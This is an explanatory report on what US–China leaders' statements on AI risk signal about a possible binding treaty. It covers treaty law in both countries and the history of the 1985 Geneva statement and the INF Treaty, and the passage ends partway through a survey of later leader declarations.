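# US–China leaders' statements on AI risk and the prospects of a treaty

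## What leaders' statements are, and what would count as binding rules on AI

Since November 2023 the presidents of the United States and China have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence at meetings in Woodside (California), Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They have agreed that their officials should hold talks on AI, that people and not AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should have a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. As of early December 2026 no treaty between them limits what either country may build or use. One hopeful precedent is the joint statement on nuclear war that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued in Geneva in 1985, two years before their countries signed a binding missile treaty. Other declarations by leaders led to nothing. How well such statements predict binding rules depends partly on what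 kind of statements they are and on what counts as a rule.

### Forms of statement

A leader-level statement is anything that two heads of state jointly declare, or that officials say the leaders agreed to, at a meeting or on a call. These statements differ mainly in who approved the wording.

A joint statement commits both sides most firmly, because both governments have negotiated and published a single text and neither can later dispute what it contains. It can include points on which they disagree. Brookings' *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken's meetings in Beijing* (2023) describes the three joint communiqués on which US–China relations still rest as exercises in setting out differing views next to shared ones.

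Without a joint text, each government publishes its own account of the meeting, known as a readout, which the other side has not approved. A point that appears in both readouts still carries some weight, because each government has chosen to endorse it publicly. But the two governments may later describe the same point differently. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made parallel statements on hacking. The China scholar Graham Webster noted in *After Obama and Xi meet, their governments tell different stories* that a year later the American document called those statements "commitments" and spelled out a promise not to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, while the Chinese document called them a "consensus" and left out commercial espionage. Translation does not explain the difference, because the Chinese text used its own word for "commitment" dozens of times on other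 subjects.

A point that only one side reports is weaker still, because it is hard to hold a government to a commitment that only the beneficiary has published. Such points often appear in a fact sheet, a government's list of the results it claims from a meeting. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House fact sheet listed Chinese commitments to address American concerns about rare earths, the metals that go into magnets and electronics. China's readouts did not mention rare earths, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

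An official's later remarks rank lowest. On November 20, 2026, a day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to launching a "major military operation". A drone strike on a single truck involves a military decision but is hardly a major operation, so these wordings would make quite different rules. To issue a joint statement, negotiators would have had to choose one.

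### Why two accounts of one meeting differ

The two governments can publish different accounts of a meeting without either one lying. Webster explains the differences by saying that each government writes for its home audience, and Brookings adds other reasons. Beijing uses its readouts to reassure citizens that their leaders stood up for the country, to let its bureaucracy know that it may deal with Americans again, and to convey its expectations to Washington. The 2016 Chinese document listed so many topics that Webster doubted the presidents had discussed them all in a short meeting. He suspected that some were included to show top-level support for work by lower-level officials.

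A government may also leave a promise out of its readout to keep its options open. In The Asia Group's reading, Beijing may have omitted rare earths to preserve its bargaining position and some latitude over how it carried out the promise. A government can also use a readout to recast what the other side said. According to Brookings, Chinese officials collected separate remarks by members of the Biden administration into a list of "five noes", including no new Cold War and no support for Taiwanese independence, and then called on Washington to honour them as commitments.

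The two governments' readouts have also treated AI unevenly. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, reported that when Joe Biden and Xi first spoke by telephone after Woodside, the American readout put AI risks near the top and the Chinese one mentioned them only in passing. That gap does not prove that Xi disagreed, because leaving a point out of a readout shows only that a government did not want to advertise it. Webster also allows that the Americans may have cared about topics they chose not to feature.

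Two governments may use the same phrase and mean different things by it. After the Beijing summit, The Asia Group reported that the White House had adopted Xi's formula "constructive strategic stability". Pekingnology's *Beijing Did Not Simply "Write the Script"* objected to a similar claim in another analysis, saying that the two governments' wordings were not the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argued that the two capitals define the idea differently. It is risky to treat the phrase as a common undertaking when specialists disagree about whether the two governments used the same words.

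### What makes a text binding

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work, gives the standard definition of a treaty. A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, in one document or several related ones, "whatever its particular designation" (copy archived by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency). The United States has never ratified the convention, but its courts and executive branch generally accept it as a statement of customary law on many matters, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for the US Congress.

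A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a treaty, since a "memorandum" can be one and an "accord" may not be. A treaty can also consist of more than one document, so separate papers from Washington and Beijing would not by themselves rule one out. The presidents' statements on AI are not a treaty because the presidents did not intend them to create obligations under international law.

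The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on how to infer that intention. Its conclusions are provisional. The chair of its drafting committee, Rolf Einar Fife (2026), set out the steps in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. Lawyers first look for an express indication in the text. A clause stating that the agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient", though other provisions, such as a procedure for settling legal disputes, may contradict it. If the text is silent, lawyers weigh other elements together, including the circumstances in which the participants adopted it and how they behaved afterwards.

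Practice differs when an agreement has no clause on whether it is binding. Some members of the Commission objected to inferring that an agreement is binding because it lacks a non-binding clause. The US State Department's regulations, by contrast, presume that such an agreement is binding unless there is clear evidence of another intention. American diplomats who want to avoid an obligation therefore have good reason to state that in writing.

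### How each country takes on an obligation

American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than the Vienna Convention does. For them it means an agreement that the executive branch negotiates, the Senate approves by a two-thirds majority and the president then ratifies. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify. It can also delay ratification for decades. The Genocide Convention dates from 1948, and the United States ratified it in 1988.

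By the estimates that Mulligan cites, more than 90 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress authorizes some of these through an ordinary law, and others rest on an earlier treaty. A president can also make one on constitutional powers alone, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War.

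It is unclear whether rules on AI would require a treaty, because no court has established which subjects do. By custom, arms control agreements usually go to the Senate as treaties. When senators approved several of these, they declared that they would consider any agreement limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as a treaty. A 1961 statute also permits such limits through legislation, and Congress used this option in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons. A binding limit on military AI would probably need either the Senate's approval as a treaty or legislation from Congress. Rules on civilian AI might need neither if the president already had the domestic powers to carry them out. The Obama administration joined the Paris climate agreement without the Senate's approval on roughly that reasoning, though critics argued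 that it had no right to.

In China, the State Council, the central government, concludes treaties. Under the 1990 law on treaty procedure (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the small permanent body of the national legislature, decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements", and the president ratifies them in accordance with its decision. These include political treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese law and any agreement that the parties choose to make subject to ratification. The law does not list arms control separately, but a catch-all clause could cover it. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval, and some need only be filed.

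More detailed measures, in force since January 1, 2023 according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties* (2022), supplement that law. They also require officials to report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them. Since Xi leads the Party as well as the state, a treaty he wanted would presumably meet little resistance at any of these stages, whereas an American president cannot be sure of the Senate's support. Formally, though, neither leader can complete a treaty that needs ratification just by agreeing to it in a meeting. Under Chinese law, when the two countries' procedures differ, the agreement enters into force only after each has completed its own and notified the other.

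### Political commitments

Governments also make promises they do not intend to be legally binding, which lawyers call political commitments. These may be long and specific. For example, the Helsinki Accords of 1975 covered borders, human rights and economic cooperation, but placed no legal obligation on the thirty-five states that signed them. Mulligan notes that such commitments can still carry moral and political weight.

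That weight can grow with repetition. In 1969 a US Senate committee complained of "commitment by accretion", in which presidents repeat a declaration so often that the country comes to feel its honour is at stake, although no single declaration bound it. The committee was concerned with promises of military help, but repeating a principle on AI at each summit could similarly make it more awkward to abandon, without making it law.

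Political commitments are also harder to trace. A US law that took effect in September 2023 requires the executive branch to report and publish non-binding instruments likely to affect foreign policy significantly, but it exempts those that rest on defence or intelligence authorities. An understanding with China about military AI could easily be exempt.

### The outcome to be predicted

The presidents' words should be judged against one outcome, a written, legally binding obligation between the United States and China that limits or regulates AI. It may be bilateral or part of a wider treaty, and an executive agreement counts as much as one the Senate approves. Both states must have accepted it, so a signature is not enough if ratification is still to come. Fife notes that unwritten agreements can also be binding, but they are excluded here because outsiders cannot check them.

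Government dialogues, shared principles and hotlines do not count as binding rules on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September on one such hotline, which this report calls the incident channel. It may prove very useful in a crisis, but even a binding agreement to maintain it would not count, because it would govern only how the two governments talk to each other and leave them free to build and use whatever AI they like.

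In November 2026, a UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva considered whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The delegates settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). That decision does not count as a binding rule on AI, but a binding protocol that came out of it would, if it regulated AI and both Washington and Beijing accepted it. In the same week, Bessent announced the presidents'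 agreement on humans in military decisions. A government can consistently endorse a principle and resist a treaty on a closely related subject if it wants to keep the principle out of law.

### When a statement is evidence

A leader's statement is evidence for a coming treaty only if leaders make such statements more often when a treaty is coming than when one is not. If they make them equally often either way, a new statement, even one made on a solemn occasion, should not change a forecast.

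Forecasts usually start from the base rate, which is how often the outcome followed in comparable past cases. If a bus has been late on most winter mornings, a passenger who has not yet heard the traffic news should expect it to be late tomorrow.

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, or how much more often it appears when the outcome is coming than when it is not. Packed suitcases in a neighbour's hall strongly suggest a trip, because people seldom pack when staying at home. This ratio and the base rate together determine how far a statement should move a forecast.

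Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or going back on. "We must have lunch some time" is cheap talk, unlike paying for the table in advance. Leaders can engage in cheap talk just as easily whether or not they want a treaty, so it is weak evidence of what they want, with a likelihood ratio close to one.

The form of a statement therefore matters to forecasters as well as lawyers. An official can make a remark on television with little effort or risk, but a joint statement requires both governments to bargain over the words, and each can later quote them back to the other. Still, if two governments issue a joint statement at every summit, a new one is weak evidence of what they will sign. The statements people remember are also a poor sample, because declarations that led to treaties are far more likely to appear in history books than those that didn't.

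## From the 1985 Geneva statement to the 1987 missile treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev issued their joint statement in Geneva on November 21, 1985. On December 8, 1987, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty's origins predate the statement, since the two governments had been arguing over these missiles for six years when the leaders met in Geneva, and the treaty's central idea had been proposed four years earlier.

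### Missiles in Europe before the summit

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was installing the SS-20, a missile that threatened Western Europe but could not reach the American mainland. NATO, the Western military alliance, responded in 1979 by deciding to seek negotiations on missiles of this range. If those failed, the United States would install 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recount in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*. The Pershing II alarmed Soviet leaders because it would leave them little time to react. The Soviet side and Western peace groups estimated its flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts estimated 15 to 20.

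On November 18, 1981, Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. He would cancel the planned missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types. Hunt and Reynolds's *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988* says that Reagan meant the offer sincerely, but that the Pentagon regarded it as a public relations gesture and American hawks expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse. The deal would have required it to give up missiles it already had in exchange for NATO not installing new ones.

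Relations worsened in 1983. In March Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to build space-based defences against ballistic missiles. He presented it as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such defences could strike first and survive the retaliation. That autumn, as NATO began to install its missiles, the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks.

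Before the summit, in January 1985, US secretary of state George Shultz had persuaded the Soviet government to resume negotiations. The new Nuclear and Space Talks opened in Geneva in March, the month Gorbachev became Soviet leader, but had stalled by October. RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, attributes this to a dispute over the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The United States insisted on an interpretation that would let it test SDI in space.

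### The joint statement of November 21, 1985

In the Geneva statement's most famous sentence, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985), words that later leaders have reused. They also stressed the importance of preventing any war between their countries, nuclear or conventional, and declared that they would "not seek to achieve military superiority". They did not define superiority, so nobody could have checked whether they kept that promise.

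People quote the instructions to the negotiators less often. The leaders agreed to accelerate the Nuclear and Space Talks and called for early progress where the two sides had common ground. They named two such areas, "the principle of 50% reductions" in nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", and "the idea of an interim INF agreement". They also promised that negotiators would settle effective means of verification while working out the agreements.

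These instructions were much less ambitious than the treaty that followed. The leaders endorsed an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles but did not mention abolishing them. They said the 50 percent cut would be "appropriately applied" without specifying which weapons it would cover. Much of the remaining text covered other subjects, including chemical weapons, consulates in New York and Kiev, fusion research and student exchanges. The leaders also acknowledged that "serious differences" remained on critical issues.

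The sentence on nuclear war came from Reagan. Gorbachev had suggested an understanding on the "inadmissibility of nuclear war", and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had proposed wording. Reagan replied with his own formula in *Letter From President Reagan to Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev*, saying he had "repeatedly made clear" that this was his view. This part of the statement therefore committed Reagan, at least, to little that was new.

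The rest of the document took more work. The Americans had come without an agreed draft because officials in Washington were fighting over SDI. At dinner on November 20, Shultz complained that the drafting was going backward and that Soviet negotiators were tying a cultural agreement to one on airline routes. Gorbachev said no document would be better than "an anemic one", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Two officials, Rozanne Ridgway and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, then negotiated until about six in the morning, according to the department's *Editorial Note* on the summit. Reagan wrote in his diary that the text came out as the Americans wanted because Gorbachev had told his aides to stop obstructing it, but Gorbachev recalled that the aides had been unable to agree on wording. The American record of the dinner contains no dispute over the sentence on nuclear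 war.

Missile defence had caused the angriest exchanges of the summit. Before the meeting, Gorbachev had proposed halving both arsenals if the United States gave up SDI. Reagan insisted that SDI would be a shield, and Gorbachev at one point burst out, "Do you take us for idiots?" The joint statement repeats an aim from January 1985, to "prevent an arms race in space and to terminate it on earth", without mentioning SDI. Gorbachev could take this as a case against SDI, and Reagan could accept it because he considered SDI defensive. The wording did not settle the dispute, and their next summit broke down over it. Reagan described what they had achieved as "useful interim results" (Reagan Library, 1985).

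### From Geneva to Reykjavik

On January 15, 1986, Gorbachev published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage, the two superpowers would halve their strategic (longest-range) weapons and eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Britain, France and China would join later. The plan also required a ban on weapons in space, so it left the dispute over SDI unresolved.

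*The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, traces the 1986 abolition proposal to the Soviet General Staff under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, not to Gorbachev's reformist advisers. The General Staff's experts had a draft basically ready by mid-1985 but held it until after Geneva, when they judged that Soviet leaders were likely to accept it. They thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. One Soviet general later claimed that Akhromeyev believed the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons if the Americans accepted. Gorbachev was more hopeful because he had learned in Geneva that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

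Many American officials treated the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). He wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down", and in February he overruled advisers who wanted to call it a publicity stunt. But the Pentagon and almost all the allies opposed abolition. Reagan's formal reply on February 22 took up only the intermediate-range missiles, and Gorbachev concluded that Washington had never taken the rest seriously.

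In April a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded, and Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that "we can all feel what nuclear war would be like". He was also worried about money, and warned his advisers that without compromises the Soviet Union would enter an arms race it would lose. On September 15 he wrote to Reagan proposing a quick meeting on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and nuclear testing. He complained that there had been "no movement on these issues" since Geneva, where both leaders had promised ten months earlier to speed up the talks.

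Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and to remove all Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He also dropped the demand that British and French weapons count in the balance, which had held up earlier talks. In return he wanted both countries to keep to the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to confine work on space weapons to laboratories. By the second day the leaders had agreed to keep no intermediate-range missiles in Europe and 100 each elsewhere. But Gorbachev insisted that his offer was a single package, and Reagan would not accept the word "laboratories", so they went home without an agreement.

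The positions were closer than either leader knew. On October 30 the Politburo decided that it could accept SDI tests anywhere except in space, but it would not tell the Americans until they explained what they meant by a laboratory. Shultz wanted negotiators to discuss exactly which tests the ABM Treaty allowed. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, went to Reagan to oppose any limits on SDI, and Reagan sided with him. Hunt and Reynolds found in the archives that Shevardnadze therefore never revealed the Soviet concession.

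### Separating the missiles from missile defence

Gorbachev broke the deadlock in February 1987 by agreeing to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles alone. Early that month, a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, including former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, had visited Moscow and warned that the talks would not progress while the Soviet side insisted on a package deal. On February 25 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memorandum urging him to negotiate the missiles separately. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the decision on February 28.

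Yakovlev based his argument mainly on American politics, according to the declassified records in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Reagan had less than two years left in office. The Iran-Contra affair, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, had weakened him badly. If the Soviet Union wanted any arms agreement from him, it needed a major initiative soon. Soviet nuclear tests were also due to resume on February 26, and Yakovlev thought good news might offset the harm he expected them to do in Europe. In the archive's account, neither argument drew on the Geneva statement.

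Soviet leaders were also less afraid of SDI by then. Savranskaya and Blanton partly credit Soviet scientists who doubted that it would work, such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev. They think two summits may have mattered even more, because meeting had made the United States seem less threatening.

### The double zero

In April Shultz went to Moscow, although the US Senate had urged him to stay away because of a spying scandal at the American embassy. He wanted the treaty to also cover shorter-range missiles, which could fly between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had about 160 of these in operation and the United States had none. Shultz had instructions to ask that the United States be allowed to build up to the Soviet level. "But we want to eliminate these missiles," Gorbachev said. His offer became known as the double zero, meaning no missiles in either range.

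Gorbachev also agreed to scrap the SS-23, a new and highly mobile missile that Russians call the Oka. The Soviet military had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the range that the treaty would cover. Savranskaya and Blanton show from the transcripts that Akhromeyev, who strongly opposed the concession, was absent when Gorbachev made it. He joined the meeting after the subject had changed, but the next day's press reports implied that he had attended throughout. Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the decision a "state crime". The military's complaint was weaker than it looked, because Soviet papers from October 1987 put the missile's actual reach at up to 600 kilometres. Their drafters advised against telling the Americans.

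On May 28 a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to retire Sokolov and about 150 other senior officers, several of whom had resisted his arms policy.

America's allies also had to agree. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, thought the double zero would erode nuclear deterrence, and NATO did not endorse it until June 12. On July 9 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would extend the double zero to Asia, giving up the missiles it had expected to keep there after Reykjavik. West Germany still had Pershing IA missiles with American warheads, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised on August 26 to eliminate them once the superpowers had scrapped theirs. Shultz and Shevardnadze reached agreement in principle in September. In October Gorbachev tried to make a summit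 conditional on progress over strategic and space weapons, but he backed down when the Americans would not change their position.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. Former president Richard Nixon, Kissinger and the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft criticized it for removing nuclear weapons from Europe while leaving the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Senators with similar worries delayed its approval, according to the State Department history *Milestones*. The Senate approved it on May 27, 1988. Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow on June 1, and the treaty entered into force that day.

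### What the treaty required and how it ended

The two countries had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years for the others. They also had to destroy the launchers and close the bases to any further missile activity. By the deadline of June 1, 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles. Gassert and colleagues list them by type:

| Country | Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km | Range of 500 to 1,000 km | Total |
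|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 169 Pershing IA | 846 |
| Soviet Union | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4 | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 | 1,846 |

The Soviet Union thus gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Gassert and colleagues estimate that the missiles given up made up only 3 or 4 percent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from aircraft or ships. It also allowed each side to remove the warheads before destroying the missiles, and the United States planned to turn its Pershing II warheads into bombs.

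The treaty's inspections were as new as its cuts, and on verification, at least, the negotiators did what their leaders had promised in Geneva. Each government could monitor the other with its own satellites and other surveillance, and with five types of on-site inspection, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Inspectors could make some visits without notice. Soviet governments had long resisted such visits, but in March 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the Americans would accept on their own territory. Jack Matlock, the US ambassador in Moscow, thought this change had removed a seemingly insurmountable hurdle.

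The treaty lasted 31 years. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating it by developing a new medium-range missile. Russia began to deploy a banned cruise missile, the SSC-8, in 2017, according to Kieninger, a historian of the period. Inspections under the treaty had ended long before then, so neither side could send inspectors to settle the dispute. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and it formally did so on August 2, 2019. Gassert and colleagues point to China as another motive. The treaty bound only Washington and Moscow, and both had come to resent a limit that left China free to build such missiles.

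### Did the Geneva statement help cause the treaty?

In his memoirs, which the State Department's historians quote beside the record of the dinner, Gorbachev wrote that the promise not to seek superiority was "not just a general phrase to soothe the public", because he and Reagan had already committed themselves to giving their negotiators the necessary instructions. In Geneva the two leaders also accepted invitations to each other's capitals, which gave officials further summits to prepare for. The leaders signed the treaty at the first of those visits. The behaviour of the Soviet General Staff gives better evidence than a memoir does that the summit affected what officials did within weeks. The General Staff had held back its abolition plan for months and put it forward only after the two leaders had met.

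But most of this evidence concerns the meeting, and the leaders might have formed the same impressions of each other if they had published nothing. Hunt and Reynolds call Geneva a decisive moment because it sparked "mutual engagement", and they focus on the private talks rather than the communiqué. Gassert and colleagues also consider trust between the two men essential, but add that it would not have grown unless both sides had an interest in it.

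In one sentence of the Geneva statement, the leaders endorsed both an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles and a 50 percent cut in nuclear arms. The missile treaty followed in just over two years, but START, the treaty that cut strategic arms, took until July 1991, after Reagan had left office. Since the same leaders backed both aims on the same day, the statement cannot explain why one treaty came so much sooner. A better explanation is that the US Navy would not give up its sea-launched cruise missiles, the Soviet military wanted to keep its parity in strategic weapons, and Weinberger had persuaded Reagan to refuse any compromise on SDI.

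Alternatively, the statement may have marked a change that was already under way. Negotiators had resumed talks eight months before the leaders met. In January 1983 Reagan had approved a policy that included seeking agreements with Moscow, even as he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in public. Fischer argues in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* that Reagan's military build-up, SDI and the treaty all served his consistent wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. Soviet thinking had been shifting too. War plans had assumed that Soviet and allied armies would advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not advance even 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation.

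This account convincingly explains where the sentence on nuclear war came from. It explains the treaty less well, because Soviet planners had lost faith in a nuclear victory years before their government deployed hundreds of SS-20s. If the account is right, the statement could still be useful to a forecaster, because it could be a sign that a treaty was coming without being a cause of it.

Many Americans have credited the treaty to the missiles that NATO installed. George H. W. Bush said in 1992, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." The treaty's terms partly support him, since Gorbachev accepted the zero option that Moscow had rejected when the Pershing IIs were only planned. Gorbachev called those missiles "a gun pressed to our temple", and the Soviet military supported the treaty because it would remove them. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, rejects Bush's explanation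 and emphasizes pressure from the antinuclear movement. He points out that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American power had intimidated them. Their denials are not conclusive, because few politicians would admit giving in to a threat.

The timing is a more serious problem. The first Pershing IIs arrived in late 1983, and the Soviets responded by staying away from the talks for more than a year. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and hardened Moscow's position. The case that SDI pressured the Soviets into a deal is weaker still, because Gorbachev stopped tying a missile deal to SDI once he had become less afraid of it. The Pershings gave the Americans something to trade, but they do not explain why Gorbachev chose to make the trade in 1987.

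Gorbachev's concessions explain that better. Within about a year he had stopped insisting that British and French missiles be counted, dropped the link to SDI, agreed to scrap the shorter-range missiles and given up the missiles in Asia. He had also offered inspections that went beyond American demands. Each concession removed an obstacle to the treaty, and Politburo records show him pressing for several of them. Few people in Washington expected him to go so far. On November 24, 1987, two weeks before the signing, the CIA's deputy director, Robert Gates, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that "protect existing Soviet advantages".

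Gorbachev's reasons went well beyond the Geneva text. By Hunt and Reynolds's estimate, the Soviet Union was spending 20 to 30 percent of its national output on the military, and Gorbachev could not reform the economy without cutting that spending. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, stresses Gorbachev's revulsion at nuclear weapons and quotes his account of a drill in which he watched reports of incoming missiles and was supposed to order a strike.

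Gorbachev also needed an American president who would accept his offers. Reagan overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads. Reagan badly needed a success after Iran-Contra. The historian Sean Wilentz, quoted by Gassert and colleagues, wrote that working with Gorbachev gave him "an escape route out of his political morass". It is hard to know whether a stronger president would have been as willing to defy the treaty's critics.

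The records therefore suggest that the Geneva statement played a modest role. In it, both leaders approved the idea of a missile agreement while their negotiators were deadlocked, but the deadlock lasted for most of the following year. Wilson, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*, credits Reykjavik with propelling the negotiations, although the leaders left that summit without an agreement. At Reykjavik they had bargained over numbers of missiles and learned what each would accept. Four months later, Gorbachev dropped the condition that had blocked a deal.

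## What followed other leaders' declarations, 1971 to 2022

People remember the Geneva statement partly because a treaty followed it, so a fairer test includes similar declarations regardless of their outcome. In each case below, the leaders of major powers, or of the United States and a nuclear-armed adversary, made a joint declaration about weapons or another shared danger. A declaration counts as a success if a new binding agreement on the same subject was in force for the countries concerned within five years. The limit is arbitrary, but it leaves time for ratification, and after five years other events probably matter more than the declaration.

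The agreement has to be new because leaders often endorse texts that their diplomats have already finished. In October 1997, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin, then China's president, declared that they had taken the steps needed to carry out a 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-China Summit* (1997). In June 1998, they issued a joint statement against the export and indiscriminate use of landmines. Both countries accepted binding rules on mines within a year, but governments had already negotiated those rules in 1996. The set therefore excludes both cases. It also excludes Geneva, because its success prompted the question.

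The table's second column lists which of three things the leaders named: talks meant to produce an agreement, what the agreement would limit or regulate, and a deadline for finishing it.

| Declaration | What the leaders named | What followed | Success within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1971, Nixon and Soviet leaders on missile defences | Talks, object, deadline | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement (May 1972) | Yes |
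| November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev on strategic weapons | Talks, object, deadline | SALT II treaty (June 1979), which never entered into force | No |
| June 1998, Clinton and Jiang on nuclear targeting | Object | No agreement | No |
| June 1998, Clinton and Jiang on biological weapons | Talks, object | Talks collapsed in 2001 | No |
| April 2009, Obama and Medvedev on strategic weapons | Talks, object, deadline | New START (April 2010) | Yes |
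| June 2013, Obama and Xi on HFC gases | Talks, object | Kigali Amendment (October 2016), which the US did not ratify until 2022 | No |
| November 2014, Obama and Xi on climate change | Talks, object, deadline | Paris Agreement (December 2015) | Yes |
| September 2015, Obama and Xi on commercial hacking | Object | Similar G20 pledge, no binding agreement | No |
| June 2018, Trump and Kim on nuclear weapons | Talks, object | Talks failed in 2019 | No |
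| June 2021, Biden and Putin on nuclear war | None | Dialogue stopped in February 2022 | No |
| January 2022, five nuclear powers on nuclear war | None | No agreement | No (the five years end in January 2027) |

Three of the eleven declarations succeeded. If signing or adopting a text counts as success, five did, because SALT II was signed and the Kigali Amendment was adopted within five years. Including Geneva would change these counts to four and six out of twelve.

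### Four declarations that named a treaty

US–Soviet talks on strategic arms had made no progress for over a year when Richard Nixon read a short statement on live radio and television on May 20, 1971, as Moscow released the same text. In Nixon's *Remarks Announcing an Agreement on Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1971), the two governments committed to concentrate "this year" on an agreement to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, and to agree on some limits on offensive weapons at the same time.

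Nixon could be this specific because he had already done some of the bargaining in secret. In January 1971, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, used a private channel to Ambassador Dobrynin to offer a conditional ABM agreement. Senior American security officials did not know about these talks, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. The two countries signed two agreements on May 26, 1972, five months after Nixon's deadline. The ABM Treaty confined each side's missile defences to two areas, and an interim agreement capped offensive missiles, according to the State Department's historians. Both entered into force that October.

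Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev were just as specific at Vladivostok in November 1974. Their *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) announced that negotiators would meet in Geneva in January to work out a treaty lasting until 1985, with ceilings on strategic missiles and bombers, and on missiles carrying several warheads. The leaders thought the work could be finished in 1975, and the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, a note on what they had agreed, set the goal of signing the treaty that year.

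The negotiators then spent years arguing over American cruise missiles and the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Jimmy Carter, who defeated Ford in the 1976 election, began by proposing much deeper cuts, which the Soviet government rejected. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Six months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. It never entered into force, although both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

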